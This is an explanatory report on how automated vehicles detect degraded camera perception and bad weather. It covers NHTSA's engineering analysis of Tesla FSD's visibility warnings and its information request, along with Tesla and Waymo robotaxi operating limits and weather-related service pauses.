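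Neither UN Regulation 157 nor ISO 34503 prescribes a novelty score. The reference set for such a score may not match the operational design domain. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may still be unfamiliar to the network.

U.S. regulators have asked individual companies for some of their operating limits. *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (RTTNews, 2026) reported that when Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, NHTSA asked for the vehicle's maximum speed and its geographic and time-of-day restrictions.

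### The US investigation into Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. It has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and it includes a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

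NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal. It reports that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an improved warning system in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

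Nine incidents are evidence that the warning can fail, but estimating how often it fails would also require the number of drives in which the system warned correctly, stayed silent correctly or raised a false alarm. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes went unreported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information. It requested the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the counts of true and false alarms, and the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover. It also asked which changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how they affected missed detections. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD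 Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change could make the alert less effective at protecting drivers, even if the score and threshold stayed the same.

The letter defines reduced visibility as fog, dust or glare that the vehicle cannot clear and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights may deal with them. The alleged defect is a failure to notice degraded perception, which is closer to a failure of error prediction than of shift detection. NHTSA is therefore not asking about an alarm that fires in every unfamiliar scene.

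Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, described the investigation as still under way and covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of drivers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather but gives no figures.

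### Weather limits at robotaxi companies

Robotaxi companies have publicly relied on clocks, forecasts and local conditions to decide when to operate. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., an hour later than before. Amar Ujala reported in October 2026 that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the main obstacle to longer hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. A closing time is a crude limit, but it does not require the car to detect when its cameras have missed something.

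Waymo's recent weather trouble has mostly involved flooded streets. After some of its vehicles drove into floodwater in Texas, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026, tightened its weather limits and updated its software. A car later entered a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo also paused service that month in Atlanta and four Texas cities, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

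The opposite problem occurred in San Francisco on 18 November, when Waymo cars stopped in or near flooded intersections. Stopping kept them from driving deeper into the water but blocked traffic. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., after the streets had flooded.

Five days later, Waymo suspended Bay Area service before a storm arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November. It cited severe rain forecasts, unusually high tides and official safety advice, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reported. The forecast gave the company hours to take its cars off the roads, which no alarm based on camera images could have done. However, the suspension also stopped rides on streets that might have stayed dry.

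Waymo's message to riders on 18 November gave better roads and a clear forecast as a separate condition for restarting. An onboard alarm also needs a separate condition for switching off, such as a lower threshold than the one for switching on. Otherwise, a score that hovers around a single threshold would make the vehicle slow down and speed up repeatedly.

A company that expands to a new city may face weather it has not yet cleared its vehicles to handle. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles there in snow and other winter conditions two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).
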